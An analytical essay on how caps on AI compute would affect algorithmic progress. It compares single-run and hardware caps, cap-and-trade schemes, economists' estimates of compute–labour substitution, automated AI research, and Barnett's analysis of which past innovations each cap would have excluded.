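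Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute for research and development and plans to use 10 for a final run and 90 for experiments and other research. One government forbids any single run above 5 units, which halves the final run. Another sets no limit on single runs but halves the laboratory's total compute. The laboratory then cuts everything in proportion, so the final run also falls to 5 units, and experiments and other research fall to 45.

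| | No cap | Cap on single runs | Cap on total hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Experiments and other research | 90 | 95 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Both governments have halved the final run, but researchers under the cap on single runs have more than twice as much compute for experiments as researchers under the cap on hardware. Suppose that efficiency triples every year without a cap, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of experiment compute. After four years, efficiency would have risen 81-fold without a cap, about 91-fold under the cap on single runs, and about 22-fold under the cap on hardware. The square root is an assumption; published estimates of the elasticity disagree. On this assumption, redirected effort would have to raise the pace of research by 41% to make up for the experiments lost to the hardware cap.

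A hardware cap could reduce experiments more than the table suggests, because experiments also compete with paying customers for compute. If OpenAI had lost half of its $6.8 billion of compute in 2024 and kept serving its users as before, it would have had $1.6 billion left for research and development instead of $5 billion. If it had also protected its final runs, the rest of its research and development compute would have fallen from $4.5 billion to $1.1 billion, a cut of about three quarters. A company under pressure to earn revenue might well choose this, although one that feared falling behind could turn customers away instead.

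The cap on single runs looks better for efficiency research, but the illustration overstates its benefits in some respects. Developers sometimes test a method at close to full size, and a low cap would rule out those tests. A laboratory might also use its freed chips to serve customers, or order fewer chips in the first place because one of the main reasons for buying them has gone. The cap helps experiments on balance only if the laboratory keeps most of its planned compute and gives it to researchers.

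### The dispute over overhang

Much of the argument about compute caps has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often write about the dangers of AI, and it is often discussed under the name "overhang". A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that builds up while a limit is in force and becomes usable all at once when the limit ends. Members also worry about an overhang of methods. If researchers spend the years under a cap learning to do more with less computing power, whoever lifts or breaks the cap could use the methods they discovered on far larger machines.

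This worry depends on researchers finding different things under a cap, which some members expect. A researcher who will have twice as much compute next year looks for methods that make good use of it, while one who knows that the budget will never grow has reason to question the basic design. On this view, laboratories have neglected large but risky gains because scaling up was easier. Members' examples include network designs that need less compute to run and training with much less precise numbers. They add that such ideas can be tested with little compute because they save so much of it.

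Sceptics reply that laboratories already want these gains, because any method that gets more out of a fixed budget and still works at larger scale is valuable to a company that is scaling up. It would be surprising if such methods were easier to find under a cap and yet nobody was looking for them now. The easiest discoveries under a cap might be methods that work only at small scale, since researchers today discard those. They would improve capped models but add little to an overhang, because they would stop helping once larger runs resumed.

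At OpenAI's 2024 level of spending, a method that halved the compute needed for every training run and experiment would have saved the company about $2.5 billion a year. Suppose a cap then halved the amount of compute, and the resulting scarcity doubled the value of each remaining chip-hour. The method would save half as many chip-hours, each worth twice as much, so its total value would still be $2.5 billion (the middle row of the earlier table). A cap adds to the existing incentive to save compute only if the value of compute rises faster than its quantity falls. The sceptics are therefore right that scarcity alone doesn't establish the claim. Their argument is weaker against the idea that a cap changes researchers' habits, because large companies may prefer safe, small improvements even when a bold attempt would bring larger gains on average.

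A second disagreement is over how much a halt to ever larger training runs would slow gains in efficiency. Some hold that it would hardly slow them, because researchers find new methods through many small runs and extrapolate from the results. Others reply that compute produces algorithmic progress. They argue that comparing old methods with new ones shows how much compute the new ones save, but not whether anyone would have found them without increasing amounts of compute for trial and error. They also note that some celebrated network designs had forerunners decades earlier, when nobody had enough compute to show that they were good.

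The two camps largely have different caps in mind. The first means a limit on single runs, under which small experiments continue and chips keep getting cheaper, while the second means a general stagnation of compute. Each could be right about its own case, as in the illustration above. They still disagree about whether small trials are a reliable guide to large runs.

Critics also question the hardware side of the overhang. *yams's Shortform* calls for an end to appeals to compute overhang, arguing that AI progress has itself greatly accelerated chip production. If a cap slowed that progress, companies would build fewer chips, and fewer would be available when the cap ended. A commenter adds that data-centre construction has also led to attempts to build and restart nuclear power plants. Neither estimates how far chip production would fall, but a fall is plausible and fits the market size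 effect. The objection is weaker when governments deliberately let the stock of chips grow.

Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, calls for a deal in which the United States and China would pause software progress from about 2030 but keep building up compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster, run about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore go 25 times faster than without the deal. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would go about 600 times faster.

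Forethought leans towards the reverse, at least at first, which means freezing chip construction and letting capabilities grow slowly through software. Idle hardware would then not accumulate. Redirecting research from scale to methods would be the purpose of the policy. Because software leaks more easily than hardware, the proposal would strongly favour algorithms that work well only on large amounts of compute, so that a small secret project could not use them. Forethought is not sure which of the two routes is safer, because growth through compute may produce systems whose reasoning people can follow more easily.

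### Cheaper training and larger training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why efficiency and scale are more closely linked than much of this debate assumes when it treats one as a substitute for the other. When training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given sum of money also buys better performance for everyone who spends it (the performance effect).

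Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A student who could not have afforded it in 2017 could do so four years later, while a company that still had $1,000 could now train something much better. The extended version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), writes the relation as

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

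where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, and both help large and small spenders alike.

In a model by Pilz and colleagues, a new method that makes training ten times as efficient lets a developer spending $10 million match what one spending $100 million could do before. The larger developer can now do what would previously have cost $1 billion, so it keeps its lead. In the model, it loses that lead only near a performance ceiling, as in the recognition of handwritten digits, where programs have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s and further gains hardly matter. Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that all developers have the same methods and that each developer's spending stays constant. In practice, leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept some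 methods secret, which widens the gap.

A developer that wants the best model therefore has reason to pursue efficiency and scale together, and a policy that slows scaling removes one reason to value efficiency. Under a cap on the size of a single run, the $100 million developer could still use the new method but could no longer combine it with a larger run. As chips became cheaper, the smaller developers would reach the cap too. A developer could then stay ahead in training only by using methods the others didn't have, which might make the leaders more interested in efficiency research and more secretive about it.

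The evidence on who gains most from better methods is mixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that shared algorithmic improvements raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. Technical progress had its largest effects in models below the frontier, which supports the access effect. Some developers also needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so proprietary methods could matter under a cap. The analysis excludes reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, infer that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large amounts of compute more than those with little, because the gains depend on scale. If so, a cap would make some improvements less useful, and researchers would have less reason to look for them.

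### Cap-and-trade for AI

Governments could also make compute expensive instead of forbidding large runs. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) adapt the system that the European Union and California use for carbon emissions. A public body would give large AI companies free yearly allowances of electrical power for inference. Companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later, and would have to buy more if they needed them. Any company that exceeded its allowances would face a heavy penalty. Bornstein and Bedi exempt training because they fear that a cap on all development would harm leading research.

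Each company's allowance depends on how much computing it does:

allowance = FLOP used × benchmark watts per FLOP × adjustment factor

A company whose hardware uses less power per operation than the benchmark would have allowances left over. Bornstein and Bedi then model how much computing a company chooses to do. It benefits from using x operations because the model's error, which they write as x to the power −k, becomes smaller. Each operation costs a. Without the scheme, the best choice is

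x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Under the scheme, each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold at a price b, so the best choice becomes

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a cost of 0.01 per operation, the company would use 10 units of compute without the scheme. An allowance price of 0.01 would reduce this by 29%, to about 7.1. The prediction that companies use less compute holds for any positive allowance price.

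But this is a prediction about the quantity of computing, and the model contains no choice about research. It fixes watts per operation, the effect of compute on error, and the price of allowances in advance. A company in the model can respond to the price only by computing less, not by inventing a method that achieves more per operation. If that choice were added, scarcity would raise the payoff from better methods, because the benefit has the same form as in the third row of the earlier table, but this result would depend on that assumed form. The size of the cap also doesn't affect how much a company computes, because the price of allowances doesn't depend on how many exist, as it would in a real market.

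The allowance formula rewards a company for using less power per operation, which better chips achieve, but gives only a temporary reward for using fewer operations. A company that found a way to answer the same questions with half the operations would at first have allowances to sell, but its next allocation would shrink because its recorded use had fallen. Tying allowances to the number of questions answered would preserve the reward, though the regulator would have to decide how to compare easy and hard questions. Because the scheme exempts training, a developer could also save allowances by training a smaller model for longer, since a smaller model takes less compute to run. That would favour research on efficient inference while increasing training compute.

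Bornstein and Bedi support their case by citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek's efficient models, which they attribute partly to American chip controls. They also cite the Porter hypothesis, which holds that environmental regulation makes firms more innovative and competitive. Acemoglu examined this hypothesis with his own model and found that a pollution tax encourages cleaner technology, but is certain to raise output as well only if there was little or no regulation beforehand. Compute for inference is almost unregulated today, so if the comparison with pollution holds, a mild scheme would meet that condition.

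Plan A would apply cap-and-trade more broadly, by capping total production of compute and robots and selling freely tradable permits to the highest bidder. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes this as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots combined with a basic income, because the state would give the revenue to citizens. The cap is loose by ordinary standards. Production could still grow fourfold each year, and *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a limit for the United States of 5 billion H100-equivalent chips in 2032. Demand in the scenario is so great, however, that permits are still the binding constraint. Chips would need permits whatever their use, so permits would add to the cost of experiments, final training runs and inference. A company that learned to manage with fewer chips could sell its unused permits without losing a later free allocation.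 The design would therefore pay companies in full for compute-saving methods, but it would also raise the price of the experiments needed to find those methods.

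## Estimates of how much research slows when compute is cut

How much a hardware cap slows research depends on how well researchers' own work can replace experiments. A careful researcher may need three trial runs where a hasty one needs ten, but still can't do without experiments entirely. Economists have tried to measure this trade-off, mostly to learn whether AI systems could improve themselves quickly on a fixed stock of chips. Their estimates are also relevant to how a chip shortage would affect human researchers.

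### A formula for research output

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the speed at which algorithms improve as

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of existing algorithms, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour and θ sets the overall scale. If the exponent φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a lower value means that people working side by side duplicate more of each other's efforts. F combines compute and labour into a single quantity, research effort:

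F(K, L) = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function because σ stays the same however much of each input a laboratory has. When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and a shortage of one limits output however much of the other is available. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and when it is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), known as Cobb-Douglas.

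Suppose a laboratory loses four fifths of its research compute and keeps all its researchers. Both inputs equal 1 before the cut and have equal weight, and duplication is ignored (λ = 1). If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0, researchers and compute work only in fixed proportion, so research effort falls to 0.2 and progress slows fivefold. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), effort falls to the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45, and progress slows 2.2-fold. If the two inputs are strong substitutes, with σ = 2.58, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.61, and 0.2 raised to that power is 0.37. The average of 0.37 and 1 is 0.69. Raising that to the outer exponent of 1.63 gives an effort of 0.54, so progress slows 1.8-fold.

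| Elasticity σ | Slowdown from a fivefold cut in compute | Slowdown from a hundredfold cut | Research labour needed to make up for the fivefold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 5-fold | 100-fold | No amount is enough |
| 0.71 | 2.5-fold | 26-fold | About 350 times as much |
| 0.83 | 2.4-fold | 17-fold | About 11 times as much |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.2-fold | 10-fold | 5 times as much |
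| 2.58 | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 times as much |

The estimated slowdown from a fivefold cut in compute is about the same for every elasticity from 0.71 upwards. The elasticity matters far more for very deep cuts, and for whether a laboratory can make up for lost compute by hiring more researchers. If it is below about 0.70, no number of extra researchers would make up for even the fivefold cut.

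The equal weights were chosen only for convenience. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute makes up 59% to 75% of leading laboratories' research spending. In a competitive market, that share should equal the weight γ. A weight of two thirds, which is within that range, raises the Cobb-Douglas slowdown from 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold.

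### Four laboratories, two answers

A laboratory that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will shift towards whichever input has become cheaper, and the size of the shift reveals σ. From this assumption Whitfill and Wu derive an equation that they can fit to data:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

H is the number of employees, w their wage and r the price of compute. The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. The paper reports 27 observations, one per laboratory per year, but the years it lists add up to 25.

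Many of the figures are rough estimates. The staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, and do not separate researchers from other employees. The two economists calculated average wages from total staff spending in company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For other wages, they relied on job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They based the price of compute, expressed in operations per dollar, on cloud rental rates for the chips each laboratory was probably using.

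Research compute was the hardest to measure. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each laboratory's notable models each year and divided by three, because a news report had put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training. They applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. A commenter on an online forum calculated that this method would value OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, though the company spent at least $1 billion on research in 2024. If the ratio is wrong but constant, the estimate of σ would not change, because the error would only shift the constant in the equation. But if the true ratio drifted over the decade, the estimate of σ could be wrong.

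The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. If this estimate is right, a laboratory uses about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute, so compute and labour are strong substitutes.

The alternative version starts from the idea that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so their need for compute grows as those models grow. It replaces research compute in the formula with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run:

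E = x × K/T

T is the compute the laboratory uses to train its models, and x accounts for extrapolation from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is informative enough, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

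Whether compute and labour look like substitutes depends on whether compute is measured in operations or in near-frontier experiments, because the choice can reverse the direction in which its price moved. Suppose that over several years an operation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while the largest training runs grow a thousandfold. A near-frontier experiment then becomes a hundred times more expensive relative to wages. Suppose also that the laboratory shifts its spending from wages towards compute over the same period. If compute is measured in operations, the laboratory is spending a larger share of its budget on an input that has become cheaper, as buyers do when two inputs are substitutes. If it is measured in experiments, the input has become more expensive, and the larger share suggests that the laboratory cannot replace experiments with labour.

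Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The baseline rests on better data, but adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct. The second version has a serious problem because research compute is always one third of training compute in these data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never varies. The data therefore reveal little about how laboratories substitute for such experiments, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason.

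The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the sample and method. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes. The second version's estimate stays near or below zero in every test.

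The two versions also differ on which kind of cap would slow research. In the earlier illustration, a laboratory divides 100 units of compute into 10 for a final run and 90 for experiments and other research, which is enough for nine full-size experiments. A hardware cap that halves everything leaves 45 units for research and 5 for the final run, which still allows nine experiments. If the second version is right, this cap would not slow improvement, although the laboratory would be improving smaller models. A cap that limited single runs to 5 units would leave 95 for research, enough for 19 experiments. In this version, research slows when the frontier grows faster than the compute for experiments. The baseline counts operations instead, so under it the hardware cap is the one that slows research, as in the earlier illustration.

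*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose nine authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It names experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, since laboratories devote so much of their compute to experiments, but considers it unclear whether larger training runs increase the need for experiment compute. The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which Ho and Whitfill had also proposed, but that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

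### Where the formula may fail

Where compute and labour are complements, adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips speeds up progress only to a ceiling. If the two have equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the present pace, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this calculation to examine an objection by researchers at Epoch AI, who took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. At roughly that value, even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could speed up progress to only about 6 times today's pace. At σ = 0.83 (a parameter of −0.2 in the paper's notation), the ceiling is about 30 times. Economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings from about 2 to 100 times.

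Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather doubtful. This judgement is based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, designing each one better and tuning every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has fewer such options, so a figure from manufacturing may exaggerate the bottleneck. Other routes to better AI may hardly need large experiments, and laboratories would choose the least constrained one.

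Some doubts concern the formula itself. Economists typically estimate it from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but automated research could multiply labour by many thousands. The data also show what happens when firms hire more workers, but not when workers become cleverer or faster. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a laboratory's researchers were as good as its best one.

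Studies covering longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever they have in abundance. Researchers who lose most of their chips overnight under a lasting cap will have projects that need more compute than they have left. After a few years, they may likewise have learned to plan for less compute, and the slowdown would then be smaller than the first year suggested.

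Forethought also rejects the idea that near-frontier experiments are the real bottleneck. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer such experiments than it could a decade ago. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but there is no clear sign that it did. The argument is suggestive, but individual laboratories may have bought enough chips to keep running as many large experiments as before. The available measures of progress are also mostly averages over long periods, which could hide a slowdown.

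The dispute over ceilings matters less for a moderate cut in compute. An elasticity of 0.71 gives a ceiling of 6 and one of 0.83 a ceiling of about 30, but the slowdowns from a fivefold cut are similar, at 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold. Both sides could accept that human researchers would work at somewhat less than half their former pace.

### Informal estimates, and a cut compared with a halt

Participants in forum discussions have offered estimates based on judgement rather than measurement. One expects that a fivefold cut in compute with the same human researchers would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. Another, working with a forecasting model called the AI Futures Model, assumes from interviews and surveys that ten times as much experiment compute yields 2.5 times as much research effort, which implies a 1.9-fold slowdown for a fivefold cut. A third guesses that doubling Anthropic's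 chips would raise its research output by 18%, which would imply a slowdown of about 1.5-fold for the same cut. The three estimates are close, but the first two draw partly on similar surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence.

All these figures describe the pace just after a single cut. A lasting cap on hardware also stops research compute from growing, which matters more over several years. Cunningham and colleagues assume, as a rough calibration, that the efficiency of algorithms, the number of researchers and the compute for experiments have each been tripling every year. Research effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by spending, so on these assumptions it has also tripled every year, in step with efficiency.

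Suppose that experiment compute then stops growing and that it accounts for two thirds of spending, the share Ho and Whitfill estimate for compute as a whole. Under Cobb-Douglas, research effort would grow by a factor of 3^(1/3), or 1.44, a year, and efficiency gains would gradually slow to the same rate. At that rate, four years of research would make training about 4 times as efficient, instead of 81 times. If compute and labour were complements, growth would slow further because extra researchers would add less and less.

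By contrast, a one-off fivefold cut has little lasting effect if compute afterwards grows as fast as before. On the same calibration, and with equal weights, efficiency would end up 2.2 times lower than without the cut, a delay of about nine months. The laboratory catches up in part because the easier ideas it missed are still there to find.

The AI Futures Model shows a similar pattern. According to the participant who ran it, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from experiment compute. The model forecasts AI that can fully automate coding in 2030, or in 2039 if experiment and training compute stop growing at the start of 2027. If they stop growing at the start of 2029 instead, the delay is only about a year, because laboratories would already have most of the compute they needed. These dates depend on many other assumptions, and the delays reflect smaller training runs as well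 as slower research.

### When AI systems do the research

Human researchers can go on thinking after a government takes away their chips. AI researchers cannot, because they are programs running on those chips. Whitfill and Wu express total research labour as

L = H + A × K_inf/c

where H is now the number of human researchers, K_inf is inference compute and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. A hardware cap that removes four fifths of a laboratory's chips therefore removes four fifths of its AI researchers along with four fifths of its experiments.

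If AI systems do all the research, both inputs fall fivefold, and research effort also falls fivefold whatever the value of σ, because the CES formula has constant returns to scale. If people and AI systems each supply half the labour, research slows 2.9-fold under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, compared with 2.2-fold in an all-human laboratory and 5-fold in a fully automated one.

The forum participant who expected human research to run at half speed estimated that fully automated research would slow by a factor of about 3.5. The factor is below five because many AI researchers working in parallel would duplicate one another's work, so losing most of them would slow research less than their number suggests. The participant calculated 3.3 on this basis, then rounded up because scarce chips might also slow the remaining AI researchers.

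A cap on single runs removes neither experiments nor automated researchers. Even under a hardware cap, the number of automated researchers can grow, because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Tadepalli, whose model leaves out experiments, estimates that the research done per unit of inference compute rises about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continued after a fivefold cut in chips, 21 months of progress would make up for the automated labour lost.

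Whether such a workforce could keep accelerating under a cap also depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates without limit when φ + λ exceeds 1, which they think is possible. If σ is below 1, the lack of experiments holds back the growing workforce, and progress accelerates without limit only if φ alone exceeds 1. They find this fairly implausible, because it would mean that ideas become easier to find as the field advances and that human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves. For σ equal to 1, Ho and Whitfill calculate that a compute share of two thirds cuts the return on automated research to a third, which puts all their central estimates below the level needed for an explosion.

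Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ by asking how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. As a rough check, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with the company's AI. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the reported speedup works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

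Laboratories are already moving compute towards automated research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Under a hardware cap, these systems would use chips that experiments also need, and they may not replace many human researchers yet. In a test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, and the returns fell much faster than those from paying people. The agents' results come from a single run.

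Most of these calculations also take for granted that a better algorithm is equally useful on any amount of compute. Whether improvements carry over between small and large models is a central question in the debate over self-improving AI, as Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

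Once A exceeds the training compute T, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory can train on more compute, so even a very large automated workforce would make no progress under a cap on training runs. However, they suggest, as do some LessWrong members, that researchers under a lasting limit might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups do today.

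## Past innovations checked against hypothetical compute caps

Another way to judge how much a compute cap would hinder research is to check which existing methods it would have ruled out. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a workshop paper that the institute describes as initial work. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His data support this well for research up to about 2021 but less well for later research. They also suggest that a cap on operations would have stopped very different kinds of work from a cap on hardware.

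### How Barnett measured the cost of an idea

Barnett studied Llama 3, from the American company Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, along with the earlier models they were built on. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were among the best openly available models when they came out, and both companies described the training in detail. From those descriptions, he listed 36 pre-training innovations. He chose methods that the developers used, or that inspired something they used, rather than methods that other researchers often cite.

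For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate total operations and hardware capacity. Total operations, in FLOP, cover every model the researchers trained for the paper, including those trained only for comparison. Hardware capacity is the combined speed of their chips, in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). Some of the figures came from the papers' authors, who answered his questions. He has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations.

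An experiment that takes many operations may need only a few chips, and vice versa. Finding out whether a new training procedure produces better models requires training models with it, which takes many operations but can be done slowly on a few chips. A test of whether a thousand chips can work together efficiently needs all thousand, but perhaps only for a few minutes.

Barnett sorts the innovations into six categories:

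- Architecture covers the design of the network.
- Data and tokenization covers the choice of text and the way a program splits it into tokens.
- Efficiencies make each step of training cheaper in operations, memory or time.
- Scaling laws tell developers how to divide compute between a larger model and more data.
- Scaling training covers methods for spreading one run over many chips.
- Training covers changes to the learning procedure itself.

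### The Transformer, FlashAttention and ZeRO

The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Most earlier translation programs processed a sentence one word at a time, with each step waiting for the one before. The Transformer instead uses attention, a calculation that relates all the words in a sentence to one another at once. Training on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips took 12 hours for the standard model and three and a half days for the large one. The standard model translated English into German better than the best earlier system, which had taken about 23 times as much compute to train.

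Barnett estimates that the whole project used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives almost the same total, 3.9 × 10¹⁹, for the models in the paper. These were a standard and a large model for each of two language pairs, plus 18 variants. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the estimated speed of the chips and got 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for one large model, more than twice what the rule gives for that model, so estimates of this kind can easily be off by a factor of two. On either estimate, the project was tiny by present standards. Eight H100 chips at half their peak speed would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in under three hours.

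*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) made attention faster without changing its results. A chip has a small, fast memory and a large, slower one, and ordinary attention spends much of its time moving a big table of intermediate numbers in and out of the slower one. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit into the fast memory, and recalculates some numbers instead of storing them. In one test on an Nvidia A100 chip, this raised operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. On eight A100s, a medium-sized version of the language model GPT-2 took 6.9 days to train instead of 21. Barnett estimates that the research used 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, on hardware capable of about 2,500 TFLOP/s.

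FlashAttention shows how the form of a cap affects which methods are worth using. It is very valuable under a hardware cap because the same chips finish sooner. Under a cap on operations, it brings no direct saving because attention uses 13% more operations. By contrast, many approximate versions of attention need fewer operations but often run no faster, which Dao and colleagues give as a main reason why few developers adopted them. An operations cap would give researchers a reason to return to them.

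*ZeRO* (2019) describes a way to save memory when many chips train one model. Usually each chip holds a full copy of the model and of the numbers needed to update it, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 7.5 billion parameters needs 120 gigabytes on every chip, more than the 32 gigabytes of an Nvidia V100. ZeRO divides all of this among the chips. Its developers calculated that with 64 chips, each would need only 1.9 gigabytes, but communication between chips would increase by up to 50%.

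The developers tested a partial version of ZeRO on 400 V100 chips, which Barnett counts as 50,000 TFLOP/s. He records the number of operations as negligible because they mostly measured speed, which takes only a few training steps. But they also report fully training Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model that was then the largest in the world. By the rule of thumb, that run would have passed 10²¹ FLOP after about ten billion tokens, and it continued for 300,000 steps. Barnett reasonably leaves it out because nobody needed it to find the method, though the developers did use it to help show that ZeRO works in practice.

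### What each cap would have excluded

Barnett's operations cap limits how many operations a researcher or company may perform in a given period, for instance 10²¹ FLOP a month. Cloud providers or counters built into the chips could enforce it. His hardware cap limits the combined speed of the AI chips that a researcher or company may own and use. A limit of 5,000 TFLOP/s would allow five H100s or sixteen A100s.

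An operations cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have excluded only about half of the 36 innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. Nine of the innovations, including ZeRO, needed a negligible number of operations, so even a very strict operations cap would have allowed them.

However, the two caps do not exclude the same half of the innovations. The following breakdown, counted from the table in Barnett's appendix, uses an operations cap of 10²¹ FLOP, which excludes exactly half, and a hardware cap of 7,912 TFLOP/s, the peak speed of eight H100s.

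| Category | Example | Excluded by the operations cap | Excluded by the hardware cap, where the hardware is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The Transformer | 4 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| Data and tokenization | Deleting repeated lines from web text | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Efficiencies | FlashAttention | 3 of 7 | 2 of 6 |
| Scaling laws | Balancing model size against data | 2 of 2 | No figures |
| Scaling training | ZeRO | 2 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
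| Training | Predicting several tokens at once | 5 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | | 18 of 36 | 10 of 23 |

The operations cap mainly excludes research that requires training models to test an idea. This group includes most changes to the training procedure and both scaling-law studies. The hardware cap mainly excludes methods for running large clusters, though one of these exceeds the cap by only about 1%. Of the 23 innovations with a hardware figure, only three exceed both caps.

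While a hardware cap lasted, developers might not miss the methods it had kept them from inventing. If every developer may use only eight chips, a technique for coordinating 400 has no lawful use. If the cap ended, though, developers would have to work out how to run large clusters before they could benefit from them, which would somewhat reduce the overhang that critics of caps fear.

The hardware column also leaves out the research that used the most compute. Of the 13 innovations without a hardware figure, 12 took more than 10²¹ FLOP and nine took more than 6 × 10²². Eight H100s at half their peak speed perform about 10²² FLOP a month, so they would have needed six months to three years of uninterrupted computing for each of those nine. The experiments behind multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek published in 2024, would have taken about 15 months. A hardware cap would have permitted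 all this work, but few teams would wait that long for a result.

### Rising requirements and the projection for 2028

The finding that a cap excludes "about half" of innovations is an average over 2014 to 2024, and the excluded share rose sharply during that period. Another count from the appendix shows that a cap of 10²¹ FLOP excludes 3 of the 15 innovations from before 2022, 7 of the 13 from 2022 and 2023, and all 8 from 2024.

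Excluding innovations with negligible operations, Barnett finds that the operations behind an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). The computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain just a small part of the increase. The cost of the operations behind a typical innovation therefore appears to have nearly doubled each year (2.53 / 1.3 ≈ 1.95).

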